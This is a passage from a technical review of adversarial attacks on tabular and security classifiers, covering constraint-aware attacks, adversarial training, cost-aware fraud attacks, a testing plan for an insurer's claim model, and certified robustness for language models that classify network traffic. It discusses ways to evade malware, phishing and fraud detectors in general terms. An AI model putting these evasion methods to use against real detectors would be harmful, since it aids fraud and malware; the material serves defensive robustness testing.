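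Changing few features probably helps because each change risks breaking a constraint, but this advantage disappears where equations link the features. In the traffic example, changing only one of the three numbers always makes the record impossible, and the valid evasion, (1000, 4, 250), changes two.

### Do constraints protect models?

Researchers disagree about whether domain constraints make models harder to attack, and one group has argued both sides. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues attacked models trained on two network traffic datasets. Their attacks obeyed learned constraints and still succeeded more than 95% of the time, about as often as attacks on image models. When the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features, about half the attacks succeeded. They concluded that constraints don't appear to make a domain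 robust.

The 2021 study by Sheatsley and colleagues concluded the opposite, that constrained fields are naturally more robust. It based this on the finding that up to 82% of PGD's results violated the learned rules. After a solver tried to repair them, the phishing model's accuracy under attack was up to 34 percentage points higher than before.

The two studies used different constraints. In 2020, the researchers picked the network protocol by hand as the "primary feature" and learned which other features occurred with each protocol. If the attack changed the service from TFTP, which uses UDP, to FTP, which uses TCP, it also switched the protocol to TCP and zeroed any features that never occur with TCP. These constraints govern which features can appear together but not whether their values are consistent, so the attack could lower a byte count without adjusting anything else.

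One of the attack's most common changes was to set the service to IRC, a chat system, because most IRC traffic in the data was harmless. But an attack on a web server would probably not work as chat traffic. The success rate of over 95% therefore shows that the models were easy to fool under very permissive constraints, but it shows much less about what a real attacker could do.

The 2021 result has a different weakness. The solver could change at most 20% of the features (two of the ten in the phishing data), and the researchers counted every record it failed to repair as correctly classified. It failed on about 40% of PGD's phishing results, enough to account for the whole 34-point gain even if the model misclassified every repaired record. The solver could repair almost every record from the study's other attack, which changes one influential feature at a time.

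Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this explanation by applying better attacks to the same phishing data under Valiant's rules. The best rate reported in 2021 was 60.0%. CaFA reached 87.6%, and plain PGD reached 67.1% after they tuned its settings. The rules differed slightly from those of 2021 because Ben-Tov and colleagues divided the numerical features into ranges differently. This doesn't affect comparisons within their own set-up.

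| What changed | What stayed the same | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attack: the 2021 version of PGD, then tuned PGD, then CaFA | Phishing data, Valiant's rules | 32.4%, 67.1%, 87.6% |
| The constraints: Valiant's rules, then 5,000 denial constraints | Phishing data, CaFA | 87.6%, 58.5% |
| The constraints: Valiant's rules, then 5,000 denial constraints | Bank data, CaFA | 87.8%, 27.3% |

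The first row shows that much of the apparent protection in 2021 came from a weak attack. The exact amount is uncertain because Ben-Tov and colleagues had to reconstruct the 2021 attack without public code, and their version did worse than the published figure.

In the other two rows, stricter constraints do lower the success rate of a strong attack, as expected, because constraints leave the model unchanged and only remove options from the attacker. But not all of the drop is real protection. Some of it comes from removing evasions that were never possible, which corrects an earlier overestimate, some from constraints that reject real records, as the medium set did with about 12% of bank clients, and some from the solver's failure to find repairs that exist. The true rate for the bank model could be higher or lower than 27.3%.

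The 82% violation rate is sound evidence that PGD's raw success rate overstates the danger, as long as the learned rules are roughly right. The evidence that constraints make models safe is much weaker. The six rebuilt phishing pages are real evasions of a model in a constrained field, and their validity doesn't depend on a list of rules.

### Generative models as a test of plausibility

A generative model learns what typical records look like and produces new ones. In a common design, the generative adversarial network, one neural network makes artificial records while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. An attack that searches only among records the model can generate should, in theory, stay close to plausible inputs without a list of rules.

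These models often break simple rules. In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) tested five generators on six datasets, each with 4 to 31 known constraints. In the intensive-care data, for example, a patient's highest haemoglobin level can't be below the lowest. There, 78% to 99.9% of the generated records violated at least one constraint. The rate was 4% to 100% on loan data, depending on the generator, and 3% to 11% on web addresses. The generators were making synthetic data, not attacking anything, so a search for errors didn't cause these violations.

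A generator can imitate the overall pattern of the data closely and still fail this test, because small errors add up. If it independently broke each of 31 constraints in 5% of records, about 80% of the records would break at least one.

Stoian and colleagues fixed this with an extra layer that adjusts the features one at a time. It moves each value as little as possible to fit the constraints and the values already set. If a generator gives a minimum haemoglobin level of 14 and a maximum of 12, and the layer sets the minimum first, it raises the maximum to 14. The violation rate fell to zero in every test, but a person had to write the constraints.

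The layer handles only linear inequalities, such as one feature being at least as large as another. *Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extended the approach to rules with "or" and "if", so it can express the bank rule about clients with no earlier contacts. Without the new layer, more than half of the generated records were invalid in 13 of 25 tests, and in five of those every record was invalid. Neither version can express the traffic rule exactly, because that rule multiplies two features.

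Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning*, turned four generators into attacks. Each generator starts from a real record instead of random noise, and its training minimises

L = L_gen − α · L_adv + β · ‖δ‖

where L_gen is the generator's usual loss, L_adv is the target model's error, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and α and β set the balance between them. Only one of the four, based on a design called WGAN, was clearly effective. Adding the repair layer after training raised the success rate in 38 of 48 comparisons, in one case from 31% to 93%. On intensive-care records, every version did no better than leaving the records unaltered, since the models already misjudged about a fifth of them.

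MoEvA2 was the strongest attack in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the generators were faster. The WGAN version trained in 1 to 25 minutes and then produced altered records in a fraction of a second. The paper gives the distance limit as 0.05 in its text and 0.5 above its results, so its success rates are hard to compare with those of other studies.

Limiting an attack to plausible records can also hide real weaknesses. A generator trained on past traffic will rarely produce a pattern that no one has used before, but an attacker can invent one. Mined constraints have the same problem when they forbid a combination that is rare but valid.

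Generators are also tied to the data they learned from. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, make this criticism of an earlier image attack that relied on a generator of faces. Their method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. The method changes the code and adds the resulting change in the reconstruction to the original image. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, also worked on separate collections of places and faces.

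This probably wouldn't carry over to tables. Photographs of faces and places both consist of pixels, but a bank's tables and a hospital's have different columns, so a tester would have to train a new generator for each kind of table. Adding differences can also break constraints even within one kind of table. Suppose a generator turned the possible traffic record (1500, 10, 150) into the possible record (1000, 4, 250). Adding the same difference to (1000, 10, 100) gives (500, 4, 200), which is impossible because four connections of 200 bytes carry 800 bytes, not 500.

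## Training on invalid inputs to resist valid attacks

An attacker has to turn an altered input into a real web page, program or network connection, but a defender may not need to. In adversarial training, the defender trains a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels so that it resists similar attacks. Only the model receives these inputs, so it may not matter if some are impossible. If invalid inputs work as well as valid ones, a defender in a new field could train with PGD and skip the domain rules.

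### How an impossible record can help

Adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the training data, L is the model's error on an input x with correct label y, and S is the set of permitted changes. The attack finds the most harmful change δ, and training then adjusts the model to withstand it. For PGD, S contains every change within a distance limit, including impossible ones.

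The earlier traffic detector raises an alarm when a/100 − c/20 is above 0, where a is total bytes and c is bytes per connection. PGD's impossible record, (600, 10, 140), scores −1. Suppose the defender labels it malicious, and retraining changes the formula to a/100 − c/30. The impossible record's score rises to about 1.3, and the score of the valid evasion, (1000, 4, 250), rises from −2.5 to about 1.7, so both now raise the alarm. Training on the impossible record helped catch the valid one because both had evaded detection in the same way, with a large c that lowered their scores.

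The protection is only partial. An attacker who sends the same data over two connections of 500 bytes scores −6.7 and escapes. Retraining also makes real traffic set off the alarm at four connections instead of six, which may cause more false alarms.

A more flexible model could instead learn to flag any record that breaks the arithmetic rule that all real traffic obeys. It would then catch PGD's record, which breaks the rule, but none of the valid evasions. The training objective doesn't favour learning to resist valid attacks over learning to detect broken rules, so researchers have to test which one a model learns.

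### An experiment in three fields

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran this test in three fields. They trained some models on a fast, invalid attack and others on a valid one, using equal numbers of altered examples, and then measured accuracy under the valid attack.

- **Text.** The model was DistilBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews, tweets and news articles. The cheap attack, DeepWordBug, changes characters, as in "pKorly executed comedy". The valid attack was TextFooler, which swaps synonyms. The researchers also tested every model against PWWS, a second synonym attack that they didn't use in training.
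- **Botnet traffic.** They trained neural networks on traffic from three botnets, using PGD as the invalid attack and FENCE as the valid one.
- **Windows malware.** They retrained a random forest once, with 1,500 altered examples from each attack. The valid attack edits real programs and checks in an isolated machine that they still work. The invalid ones were PGD and two versions of the genetic search MoEvA2, one with domain constraints and one without. A random forest has no gradient, so PGD attacked a substitute neural network.

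The table gives the time each attack needed per example and the share of its results that passed a validity check.

| Field | Attack | Seconds per example | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | 0.15 | 12.6% |
| Text | PWWS | 0.57 | Not reported |
| Text | TextFooler | 0.70 | 92.7% |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | 0.12 | 0% |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE | 0.95 | 100% |
| Windows malware | PGD | 0.002 | 0% |
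| Windows malware | MoEvA2 without constraints | Not reported | 2% |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 with constraints | 36 | 100% |
| Windows malware | Attack on real programs | 45.3 | 100% |

The checks are not equally strict. A proofreading tool looked for errors in the text, while a program tested written numerical constraints in the other two fields. DeepWordBug's misspelt reviews are easy to detect, but they are possible inputs and usually keep their meaning. DeepWordBug is also a text-specific attack rather than a general-purpose search, so the text experiment is weaker evidence about PGD-style training than the other two.

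The possible time savings are largest for malware. At these speeds, PGD takes three seconds to produce 1,500 examples, while the attack on real programs takes about 19 hours. MoEvA2 with constraints would save little time because it would take 15 hours.

### Full protection, partial protection and none

The next table gives the accuracy of each model under the valid attack, in percent.

| Data and valid attack | No attack training | Trained on invalid examples | Trained on valid examples |
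|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Tweets, TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Tweets, PWWS | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News, TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| News, PWWS | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware, attack on real programs | 76.3 | 76.8 (PGD) | 95.2 |

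On text, training on misspelt examples gave between 12% and 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler's examples gave. Training on TextFooler's examples also helped against PWWS, so the models had learned more than how to resist one particular attack.

The botnet result is the best evidence for training on invalid inputs, but that evidence comes mostly from the Neris dataset. The other two detectors already resisted most attacks, and the Rbot detector performed poorly even without attacks, with an AUC of 0.64 where guessing gives 0.5. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its results table gives 100% after PGD training on all three datasets, while its text gives the gain as 96% in one place and the accuracy as 99.7% in another.

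FENCE is also a fairly narrow test, because it mainly changes two features. A model that stops relying on them could resist FENCE and still be vulnerable to other valid attacks. In the earlier constraint experiments, genetic search broke botnet detectors that gradient attacks could not, so a similar search might also break the PGD-trained models.

On malware, PGD's gain of 0.6 percentage points is about six of the 1,069 test programs. Training on MoEvA2's examples, which obeyed every listed constraint, lowered accuracy slightly, to 75.8%. Training on examples that MoEvA2 generated without constraints lowered it to 75.4%. The constraints are those by Simonetto and colleagues described earlier, and they are a weak test of whether a working program could exist.

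Dyrmishi and colleagues then tried four times as many invalid examples. They extended training on misspelt text from 5 to 20 passes through the data, and raised the number of altered malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000. Neither change brought the models closer to those trained on valid examples. They didn't run this test on botnet traffic, where accuracy was already 100%.

They conclude that if invalid examples don't help at a small scale, they never will. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a fourfold increase in two fields. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) found that Android malware detectors can benefit meaningfully from more adversarial examples, and that valid examples improve robustness only under some conditions, which depend on the model and its features.

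### Does similarity to valid attacks explain the results?

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that invalid examples help when they change the same features as valid ones and move a similar distance from the original in a similar direction.

The researchers measured direction with the cosine similarity between the two changes, which is 0 when the changes are at right angles. In the traffic example, with each change written as a share of the original value, PGD's change is (−0.4, 0, 0.4) and the valid one is (0, −0.6, 1.5). Their cosine similarity is 0.66, and the valid change is nearly three times as long. For distance, they divided the length of each change by the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants. A value of 1 means the two distances are equal.

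The last column below gives the benefit of training on invalid inputs as a share of the benefit of training on valid ones, calculated from the accuracies under TextFooler, FENCE and the attack on real programs.

| Data | Cosine similarity | Distance, invalid | Distance, valid | Share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
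| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

Malware fits the explanation, since the invalid examples hardly moved, and in a different direction. But direction and distance don't explain why training on invalid examples worked better for botnets than for text. Cosine similarity is almost the same for film reviews and the Neris botnet data. The distances match closely for film reviews but differ about fourfold for Neris, although the paper calls the Neris distances similar. On these two measures, training on invalid examples should have worked at least as well for film reviews.

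The researchers use other measures to explain the difference. TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's, by 72% for positive film reviews, so DeepWordBug's misspelt examples may have missed many of the model's weak points. On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent on port 443, although PGD also changed nearly every other feature a little. Both explanations are plausible, but three fields are too few to test an explanation that uses a different measure for each, especially when the models and training methods also differed.

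Some of the malware measurements also look wrong. PGD and the two versions of MoEvA2 changed very different sets of features, yet all three have an average cosine similarity of 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.17. For MoEvA2 with constraints, the paper gives an average distance of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 629. Distances can't be negative, so 1,500 of them with that average could have a standard deviation of at most about 1. The 629 probably belongs to the attack on real programs, which the table lists with a standard deviation of 0. If so, a few extreme programs account for much of that attack's average of 42, and a typical program may have moved far less.

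Even if the explanation is right, a defender in a new field can't use it to predict whether PGD training will work. All three measures compare invalid examples with valid ones, and a field where nobody has built an attack has no valid examples. Testing the trained model with PGD again wouldn't show whether it resists valid attacks, because PGD produces invalid inputs. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest using a few valid examples, such as captured attacks, to steer an attack that needs little compute in the right direction, but they haven't tested this.

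### Features that an attack can't change

Invalid training did much better on malicious PDF files. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, altered feature lists to minimise

f(x) + λ Σ (xᵢ − x_M,i)²

where f is the detector's "malicious" score, x_M is the original malicious list, x is the altered one, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the original. They retrained the detector on the results, attacked it again, and repeated this for a fixed number of rounds or until they found no new evasions. They then tested it with a genetic attack that edits real PDF files and confirms in an isolated machine that they are still malicious.

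They also tried adding one rule to the low-compute attack, that it may not change conserved features. Changing one of these features alone would break the malware. For example, if a script does the damage, a feature that records whether the file contains a script is likely to be conserved.

The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious test files for which the real attack failed. The first two detectors use a file's structure, and the other two use its content and metadata.

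| Detector | Features | Before | Invalid training | Invalid, conserved features fixed | Trained on the real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 961 | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 135 | 2 | 100 | Not defined | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 135 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Not needed |

The last detector was already fully robust to this attack, so it doesn't show whether training helps. On the other three, training on invalid inputs gave large gains, and also holding the conserved features fixed closed most or all of the remaining gap on the two structural detectors.

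Only eight features were conserved for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. Tong and colleagues found them by removing each part of a malicious file, separately replacing it with a harmless part, and running the file after each change. If both changes stopped the malicious behaviour, the matching feature was conserved for that file. They then combined the results from many files into one list.

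A standard statistical method could not replace this test. Of the eight features it chose as most useful for SL2013, only three were conserved. Fixing only the features related to JavaScript, as an expert might, gave 100% on SL2013 but just 53% on Hidost. A defender who wants to copy this approach therefore needs a reliable way to check whether an altered object still works, which is possible for malware but much harder for medical claims.

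Tong and colleagues also tested the detectors against a different attack, which uses a generative network. Unexpectedly, most of the detectors trained on the real attack caught none of the altered examples, while those trained with conserved features caught all of them. The comparison is biased towards invalid training, because the new attack also altered feature lists and the researchers never built the corresponding files.

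Another test, which used real files that exploit a fault in how PDFRate reads its input, avoids that problem. A detector that used only the conserved features caught none of these files, but one trained with those features fixed still caught 98%. On the numerical version, a detector trained on the real attack caught 30%, while one given plain invalid training caught 100%. So invalid training sometimes protects against a wider range of valid attacks than training on one valid attack does.

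Plain training on invalid inputs also made Hidost noticeably worse at catching ordinary malware when false alarms had to stay below 1%. Fixing the conserved features reduced this kind of loss on SL2013 and the yes-or-no version of PDFRate.

### Why PDF and Windows malware gave different results

Tong and colleagues retrained their detectors over many rounds, while Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained theirs only once for malware, a difference that could matter a great deal. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used an attack meant to keep Windows malware working against random forests for three malware families. Ordinary detectors and detectors retrained once often remained vulnerable, with evasion rates as high as 90%. Repeated rounds of attack and retraining cut the rates to between 0% and 1.89%. Because one round of training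 on valid examples can also fail, the failure of one round on invalid examples is weaker evidence against using them than it first seems.

The low-compute attack on PDFs could also change its examples more. It kept searching for a less suspicious feature list, with only a small penalty for distance from the original, whereas the invalid Windows examples stayed very close to their originals.

The number of features may also matter. Bostani and colleagues report that adversarial training works better when a model has relatively few features and uses most of them, if the model and attack suit each other. The two older studies fit this pattern. Training on invalid inputs gave all the benefit of training on valid ones with 135 features (numerical PDFRate) and 756 (the botnet detectors), 71% with 961 (Hidost), 58% with 6,087 (SL2013) and 3% with 24,222 (Windows malware). A defender can count features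 without any valid examples, so the feature count is a more practical guide than direction or distance. But these few cases also differ in their models, attacks and training methods, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

### Valid training can also miss attacks

An experiment in *REPLICANT*, from August 2026, separates the effect of validity from that of variety. The researchers trained seven Android malware detectors on one of two attacks. Both attacks add the same pieces of code from harmless apps, so their examples are equally valid. The greedy attack, by Pierazzi and colleagues, picks the piece that helps most at each step. The new attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a strategy by trial and error. The table gives the average success rate of each attack after 15 rounds of training.

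| Detector trained on | New attack succeeds | Greedy attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The new attack | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| The greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on the new attack gave better average protection even against the greedy one. The researchers attribute this to variety, since the greedy attack keeps making the same few changes while the new attack produces many different versions of each app as it learns.

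The protection did not extend to changes missing from training. When the defender and attacker both had only half of the code pieces, the new attack succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors trained on it. When the attacker gained the other half, the success rate rose to 91.3%. Training only on changes known to be valid can therefore leave a detector highly vulnerable to other valid changes. PGD permits a much wider range of changes, which may be one reason that training on invalid inputs sometimes generalises well, but this study didn't test invalid attacks.

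The examples were built to be valid, but their validity wasn't tested. The researchers worked out how each piece of code would change the features and ran the attacks on feature lists. The earlier retest of the greedy attack's software showed that such apps don't always behave as they did before being changed.

Training on attacks also has to continue after a detector is in use. When a detector was updated monthly for three years with new apps but no new attacks, a fixed attacker's success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of attack training to each update kept the rate at 0.6%. An attacker who also adapted every month would probably do better.

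### Valid feature lists without real files

Defenders can avoid much of the work of valid training if they know how real changes would appear in the features. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, used this approach on a model from a commercial antivirus product that reads reports of what a program did when it ran. Making real altered programs and running each for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years. The researchers instead edited the reports, allowing only edits that a working program could produce, and finished in about 45 hours. Attack success fell from nearly 100% to nearly 0% after several rounds of training.

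They also prove that a model resists a fraction p of attacks exactly when the best possible attack strategy succeeds on the remaining 1 − p. The measured 0% comes from a learned strategy, which may not be the best one, so it doesn't prove the model is safe.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that defenders should train on every change that attackers can actually make, and only on those. The Android results fit the advice to cover every such change, since detectors were left exposed when training omitted some. Excluding impossible changes is harder to reconcile with the botnet and PDF results, in which training on impossible examples gave strong protection.

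Their shortcut saves running time but still requires expertise. They had to decide which entries in a report an attacker could add or replace without breaking the program, and which other entries had to change at the same time. A defender who can write those rules has already done much of the work of designing a valid attack.

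## Assessing a system in a new domain

Suppose an insurer uses a model to flag false medical claims, and nobody has yet built an attack on such a model. The insurer wants to know how many of the false claims it now catches would get through if the people filing them altered them first. General-purpose search, a rule-based attack and a proof that some claims cannot be altered to get through can together put a lower and an upper limit on that number, though no single method can determine it.

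### What the attacker controls, needs and pays

The tester should study the biller before the model. A dishonest biller chooses the codes, dates, units and charges on a claim, but can't edit the patient's claims from other clinics. The biller can influence some features only slowly, such as the clinic's average claim size over the past year. Whatever the biller changes, the claim must still result in payment for treatment that never took place.

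The tester also needs to know which changes are worth making. Attacks on images usually have to be invisible, but Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that invisibility is often irrelevant for tables. In their example, a fraudster raises a transaction from $200 to $2,000. Anyone can see the change, but if the detector misses it, the fraudster earns far more. They therefore measure attacks in money. If g is what a successful attack pays, and c(x, x′) is the cost of turning the original record x into x′, the attacker's profit, or utility, is

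u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

The attacker goes ahead only if u reaches some minimum. With invented prices, a biller whose false $600 claim keeps getting caught might have these options:

| Change | Cost | Claim pays | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the treatment date | $1 | $600 | $599 |
| Add a forged referral letter | $100 | $600 | $500 |
| Cut the units from six to two | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Register a new clinic | $2,000 | $600 | −$1,400 |

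The new clinic loses money on a single claim, but spread over 50 claims it costs $40 per claim. Kireev and colleagues add up a price for every changed feature of every record, so their model doesn't spread the cost of one purchase over several records. A tester who uses it should ask which purchases an attacker could reuse.

Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower limit on the attacker's costs, not exact prices. A model that withstands billers who pay $50 for a forged letter also withstands those who pay $100. Overestimating the costs is more dangerous than underestimating them, because it leads the tester to dismiss attacks that would make a profit.

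Kireev and colleagues tested an attack on about 600,000 card transactions. They let the attacker change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for $20, and counted the transaction amount as the attacker's gain. The attack repeatedly makes the change that shifts the model's score most per dollar. It evaded TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on nearly all the transactions it tried, with an average profit of $125. The average profit against other models was as low as about $10.

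On home-loan applications, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000 because the whole loan counted as gain. That measure suits a borrower who plans to disappear with the money but not one who expects to repay it. The costs are also hypothetical, although some come from prices on darknet markets.

### A model that ignores changeable features

The tester can try a simple defence before building any attack. Kireev and colleagues trained and ran models with every feature an attacker could change set to zero, so that changing those features could not affect the output. The table compares the accuracy of these masked models with that of ordinary ones.

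| Data | Ordinary model | Masked model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Masking barely reduces the detector's performance on the Twitter data, so its owner could adopt the masked model and skip the rest of the assessment. On the loan data, the masked model is only slightly better than guessing, so the lender has to keep some features that applicants can change and find out how much damage applicants can do by changing them.

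The protection depends on how completely the changeable features are listed. If the insurer masks the number of units on a claim but leaves in the total charge, the biller can still influence the model through the total.

### From a quick search to a full attack

The insurer should decide before testing what result would change its plans. Suppose the insurer would replace the model if more than 25% of the false claims could get past it. Testing can stop once the lower limit on that share rises above 25% or the upper limit falls below 25%. It can also stop if the next step would cost more than the losses it might prevent.

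| Step | Reason to stop | Reason to go on |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose search | Many claims escape after a plainly valid change, such as moving a date by one day | Successes of doubtful validity, or no successes |
| Search with constraints | An exhaustive search finds nothing under constraints that allow every valid claim | Successes that obey the constraints, or a search that may have missed some |
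| Rebuilding a few successes | Enough of them work to settle the insurer's decision | Too few work to settle it, and the possible losses are large |
| Rule-based attack | The valid success rate passes the agreed level | It stays below that level, and nobody has shown that the remaining claims are safe |

In the first step, the tester looks for features that strongly affect the model and that the biller controls. The raw success rate matters much less here.

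Next, the tester can take the known constraints from the claim form and the code that computes the features, then mine others from past claims. It is best to have an expert check the mined rules. For example, if no past claim combines two procedure codes, a clinical coder can say whether the combination is impossible or just rare.

The tester then tries to turn some of the successes into real objects. In the insurer's case, the tester writes complete claims with supporting documents, asks a clinical coder to examine them, and runs them through a test copy of the system. The tester can pick the most promising successes to show that a weakness exists, but needs a random sample of the successes to estimate how many of them are valid.

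Rebuilding also shows how difficult or expensive a change is, which the feature list does not. When Ben-Tov and colleagues rebuilt phishing pages, they could easily make small changes to an address, but they note that a drastic change might have required buying a new domain. Changing only the links on a page was also simpler than changing several parts that depended on each other.

A full rule-based attack makes sense when the possible losses are large and the earlier steps have not settled the decision. The first rules can come from the rebuilt successes. For example, if a false claim escaped detection because the tester split one long visit into two short ones, the rules should include splitting visits. AI agents can now do much of the design and coding, so most of the expense may be the expert's time checking that the rules are safe.

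### A quick test of language models that classify traffic

Li's July 2026 study of language models as network traffic classifiers shows what the first step can reveal. The models read each record as text that lists features such as the number of bytes sent and the length of the connection. Li trained XGBoost, a tree-based model, on public data and attacked it by changing only features that the sender sets directly. Li then tested the altered records on seven open-weight language models, which the attacker did not have to query to create the records.

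The study covers the 27 combinations of model and dataset that met a fairly low standard on ordinary traffic. The table gives average attack success rates on records that the models classified correctly before the attack. The gradient attack is a version of PGD that estimates slopes from small changes, and the greedy attack changes one feature at a time. LightGBM is another tree-based model.

| Dataset | Language models, gradient attack | Malicious traffic only | Language models, greedy attack | LightGBM, gradient attack |
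|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 39% | 11.3% | 32.0% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 41% | 2.7% | 32.7% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 78% | 37.8% | 47.8% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 64% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 57% | 2.7% | 44.1% |

The figures for malicious traffic are the most relevant to security because they exclude harmless records that the attack turned into false alarms. They are higher than the overall rates on every dataset.

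Language models were far more vulnerable than LightGBM on RT-IoT2022 but less vulnerable on HIKARI-2021, so the study doesn't support a general ranking of the two by vulnerability. A small neural network seemed almost immune on four of the five datasets, with attack success rates between 0.9% and 6.4%. Li thinks this is probably because attacks designed on a tree-based model transfer poorly to a neural network.

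The choice of search made an even larger difference. A tester who ran only the greedy attack on RT-IoT2022 would have measured 0.5%, while the gradient attack gave 54%. It therefore makes sense to run at least two quite different searches before concluding that a model is hard to fool.

Li also compared the attack with random changes to the same features, each by up to 15% of the feature's range. On RT-IoT2022, random changes fooled the language model LLaMA3-8B 45% of the time, and the targeted attack did so 61% of the time. Much of the weakness was apparently plain instability, which a tester could find without an attack. When Li presented the records as JSON instead, random changes did at least as well as the targeted ones.

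Some of the successful attacks relied on fractional values for features that must be whole numbers, such as packet counts. On NSL-KDD, rounding these values reduced success by 3.6% when features could change by 5% of their range, and by 22% to 26% when they could change by 15% or more.

None of these rates is a lower limit on real vulnerability, because the attack can produce inconsistent records and Li didn't replay any altered traffic. But they are a good reason to test further. A defender who uses one of these models could take a random sample of the altered malicious records that fooled it and try to send them as traffic over a test network.

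### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the model's output for a particular input. If that set includes every valid change, the input has no valid evasion.

Randomized smoothing can produce certificates for almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise in each feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has a probability p of more than one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change whose straight-line length is at most

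R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.32. The classifier can only estimate p from a sample of copies, so it uses a cautious lower estimate. If that estimate isn't above one half, it abstains.

Adding noise to every feature gives a certificate that covers changes to every feature, but the noise can make the classifier abstain often. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, July 2026) therefore adds noise only to the features the sender controls directly, so its certificate covers only changes to those features.

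The radius also has to be large enough. On CIC-IDS-2018, the sender directly controls 14 features. If each can change by up to 0.05 on the normalized scale, the total change can have a length of up to 0.05 × √14, or about 0.187, so a certificate needs at least that radius to cover all such attacks. The table gives the share of test records that the smoothed model both classified correctly and certified at the required radius.

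| Dataset and training | Required radius | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, two noisy copies | 0.187 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, two noisy copies | 0.250 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, two noisy copies | 0.260 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| RT-IoT2022, four noisy copies | 0.260 | 65.5% | 64.9% |

"Noisy copies" are extra versions of each training record with noise added. Models trained without them were too unstable to certify well. At a smaller radius of 0.05, these models reached 14% to 57% on the first two datasets, compared with 68% to 100% for models trained with noisy copies. Adding more copies didn't always help. On CIC-IDS-2018, going from two copies to four lowered LLaMA3-8B's result at that radius from 76% to 61%.

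Restricting the noise to controllable features seems to matter less than the headline comparison suggests. On CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B abstained on 68% of records when the noise affected every feature and on 8% when it affected only the controllable ones, but the model had trained only on the second kind of noise. When the comparison was with models trained on noise in every feature, the advantage of restricting it shrank to between 4 and 19 percentage points on that dataset at the 0.05 radius. On HIKARI-2021, noise in every feature worked better for LLaMA3-8B, with 99% against 82%.

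Li also certified the models trained on full noise, using random sets of features the same size as the controllable set. The random sets averaged 72%, against 70% for the controllable set. The reason to choose the controllable features is that they make the certificate relevant to a real attacker. Where full noise does equally well, an auditor should prefer it, because its certificate also covers features that the attacker can influence indirectly.

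An attack and a certificate together give a lower and an upper bound on the share of records that are vulnerable. For Qwen3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, a transferred attack with changes of up to 0.05 fooled the smoothed model on 8.6% of the records it had classified correctly. The model classified about 79% of all records correctly, and the certificate for changes of that size covered 55% of all records, or about 70% of the correctly classified ones. So between about 9% and 30% of the correctly classified records are vulnerable to these changes.

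### What the traffic certificates leave out

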